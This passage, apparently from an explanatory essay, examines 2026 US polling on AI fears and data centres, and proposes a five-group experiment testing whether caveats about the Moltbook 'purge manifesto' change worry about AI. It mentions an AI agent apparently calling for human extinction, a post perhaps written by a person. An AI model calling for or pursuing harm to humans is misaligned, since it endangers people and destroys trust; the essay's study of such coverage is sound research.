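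Data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems, gave people another reason to resent AI that spring, apart from any fear that it was dangerous. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 65% of Americans opposed having one built in their community. Of those opponents, 72% gave electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, so the poll can't show whether some opponents also feared AI itself.

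News reports on the poll did not connect it to rebellious bots. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) described fears about jobs and education while four technology companies planned to spend a combined $650 billion. Two weeks after the first Moltbook headlines, YouGov (2026) had found that most Americans thought companies were investing too much in AI.

Even a sharp rise in February would not have shown that Moltbook caused it. Layoffs, electricity bills and other headlines could also have changed people's views, and a national poll has no comparison group that experienced all of these but missed Moltbook. Quinnipiac and YouGov break their results down by age, sex and party, but not by whether people had heard of the site. That breakdown would not have settled the question, since people who already feared AI may have been more likely to read about bots calling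 for extinction.

YouGov's flat results make a very large effect unlikely, unless something else was improving people's opinion of AI at the same time, but its polls would easily miss a small one. Suppose one adult in five saw frightening coverage, and it made one in ten of those people newly concerned about extinction. National concern would rise by two points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, a pollster would need nearly 10,000 people in each of two polls, even with perfectly random samples, and YouGov had about 1,100.

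A higher number would also need careful interpretation, because people can believe in a danger without giving it much thought. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. AI is also not the first cause of extinction people think of. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which let respondents choose up to three of the most likely causes, 55% chose nuclear war.

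### A study that could answer the question

An experiment could separate the effect of the hostile post from the effect of the way news outlets reported it. Researchers would write one realistic news article about the post and assign people at random to five groups:

- **No hostile post.** These people read an article about AI that is neither comforting nor alarming, such as a report on a trade fair.
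- **No caveat.** The article reports that an AI agent has called for human extinction.
- **Early caveat.** The second sentence adds that a person may have written the post.
- **Late caveat.** The same sentence appears in the 13th of 19 paragraphs, as it did in CNN's report.
- **Later correction.** People read the article with no caveat, and a few days later they receive a short item reporting that a person wrote the post.

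An invented post on an invented forum would work better than the purge manifesto, which many participants would already have heard of and whose author is unknown. The researchers could have a person write the post so that the correction would be true.

Participants should be free to stop reading whenever they like, and the researchers should record how far they get. A comprehension test like the one Hou and colleagues used would force everyone to reach the 13th paragraph, so a late caveat would look much more effective than it is in real life.

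The researchers would ask all participants to say who they thought had written the post and, separately, how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. A reader might accept that a prankster wrote the manifesto and still be more worried about AI, either because the article made them think about the risks or because their initial fear persisted after they stopped believing an AI had written it. Using YouGov's wording would allow comparison with national polls. The researchers would also ask about giving software access to one's passwords, to test whether the story had drawn attention away from the security risk, and about political priorities, to help distinguish a passing answer from a serious worry.

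All participants would answer the questions again about four weeks later. The researchers could not reveal that they had invented the post until everyone had done so, because telling them earlier would give every group a correction. Some participants would therefore believe a false story for a month, and an ethics committee would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

The pattern of answers would show where the fear came from. If people who saw the early caveat were no more worried than the trade-fair group, but those who saw no caveat were, the missing information would explain the extra worry. If both groups were equally worried, the threat itself would be frightening regardless of who wrote it, and a caveat would make the report accurate but do little to reduce worry. If the later correction changed people's minds about the author but not their fear of AI, a correction in March would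 be too late to reverse the effect of a January headline on that fear.

The study would have to be large. Hoes and Gilardi's frightening headlines shifted people's answers by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, compared with no headlines at all. Moving one sentence further down an article should have a smaller effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between any two groups, each group would need about 1,570 people, or 7,850 across all five. If a fifth dropped out before the follow-up, the researchers would have to recruit about 9,800. That is slightly fewer than took part in the three Zurich experiments, and more than 50 times as many as in the study of AI-only social media.

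Such an experiment would measure how a report affects its readers. To estimate the coverage's effect on the country in February 2026, the researchers would also need to know how many people read each kind of report. The best way to find out would have been to interview the same people before Moltbook opened and again a few weeks later, and to ask what they had seen in between. YouGov draws its respondents from a standing panel, so it could have gone back to the 1,133 people it questioned in early January. By December, few of them are likely to remember whether an article they read in February included a caveat.
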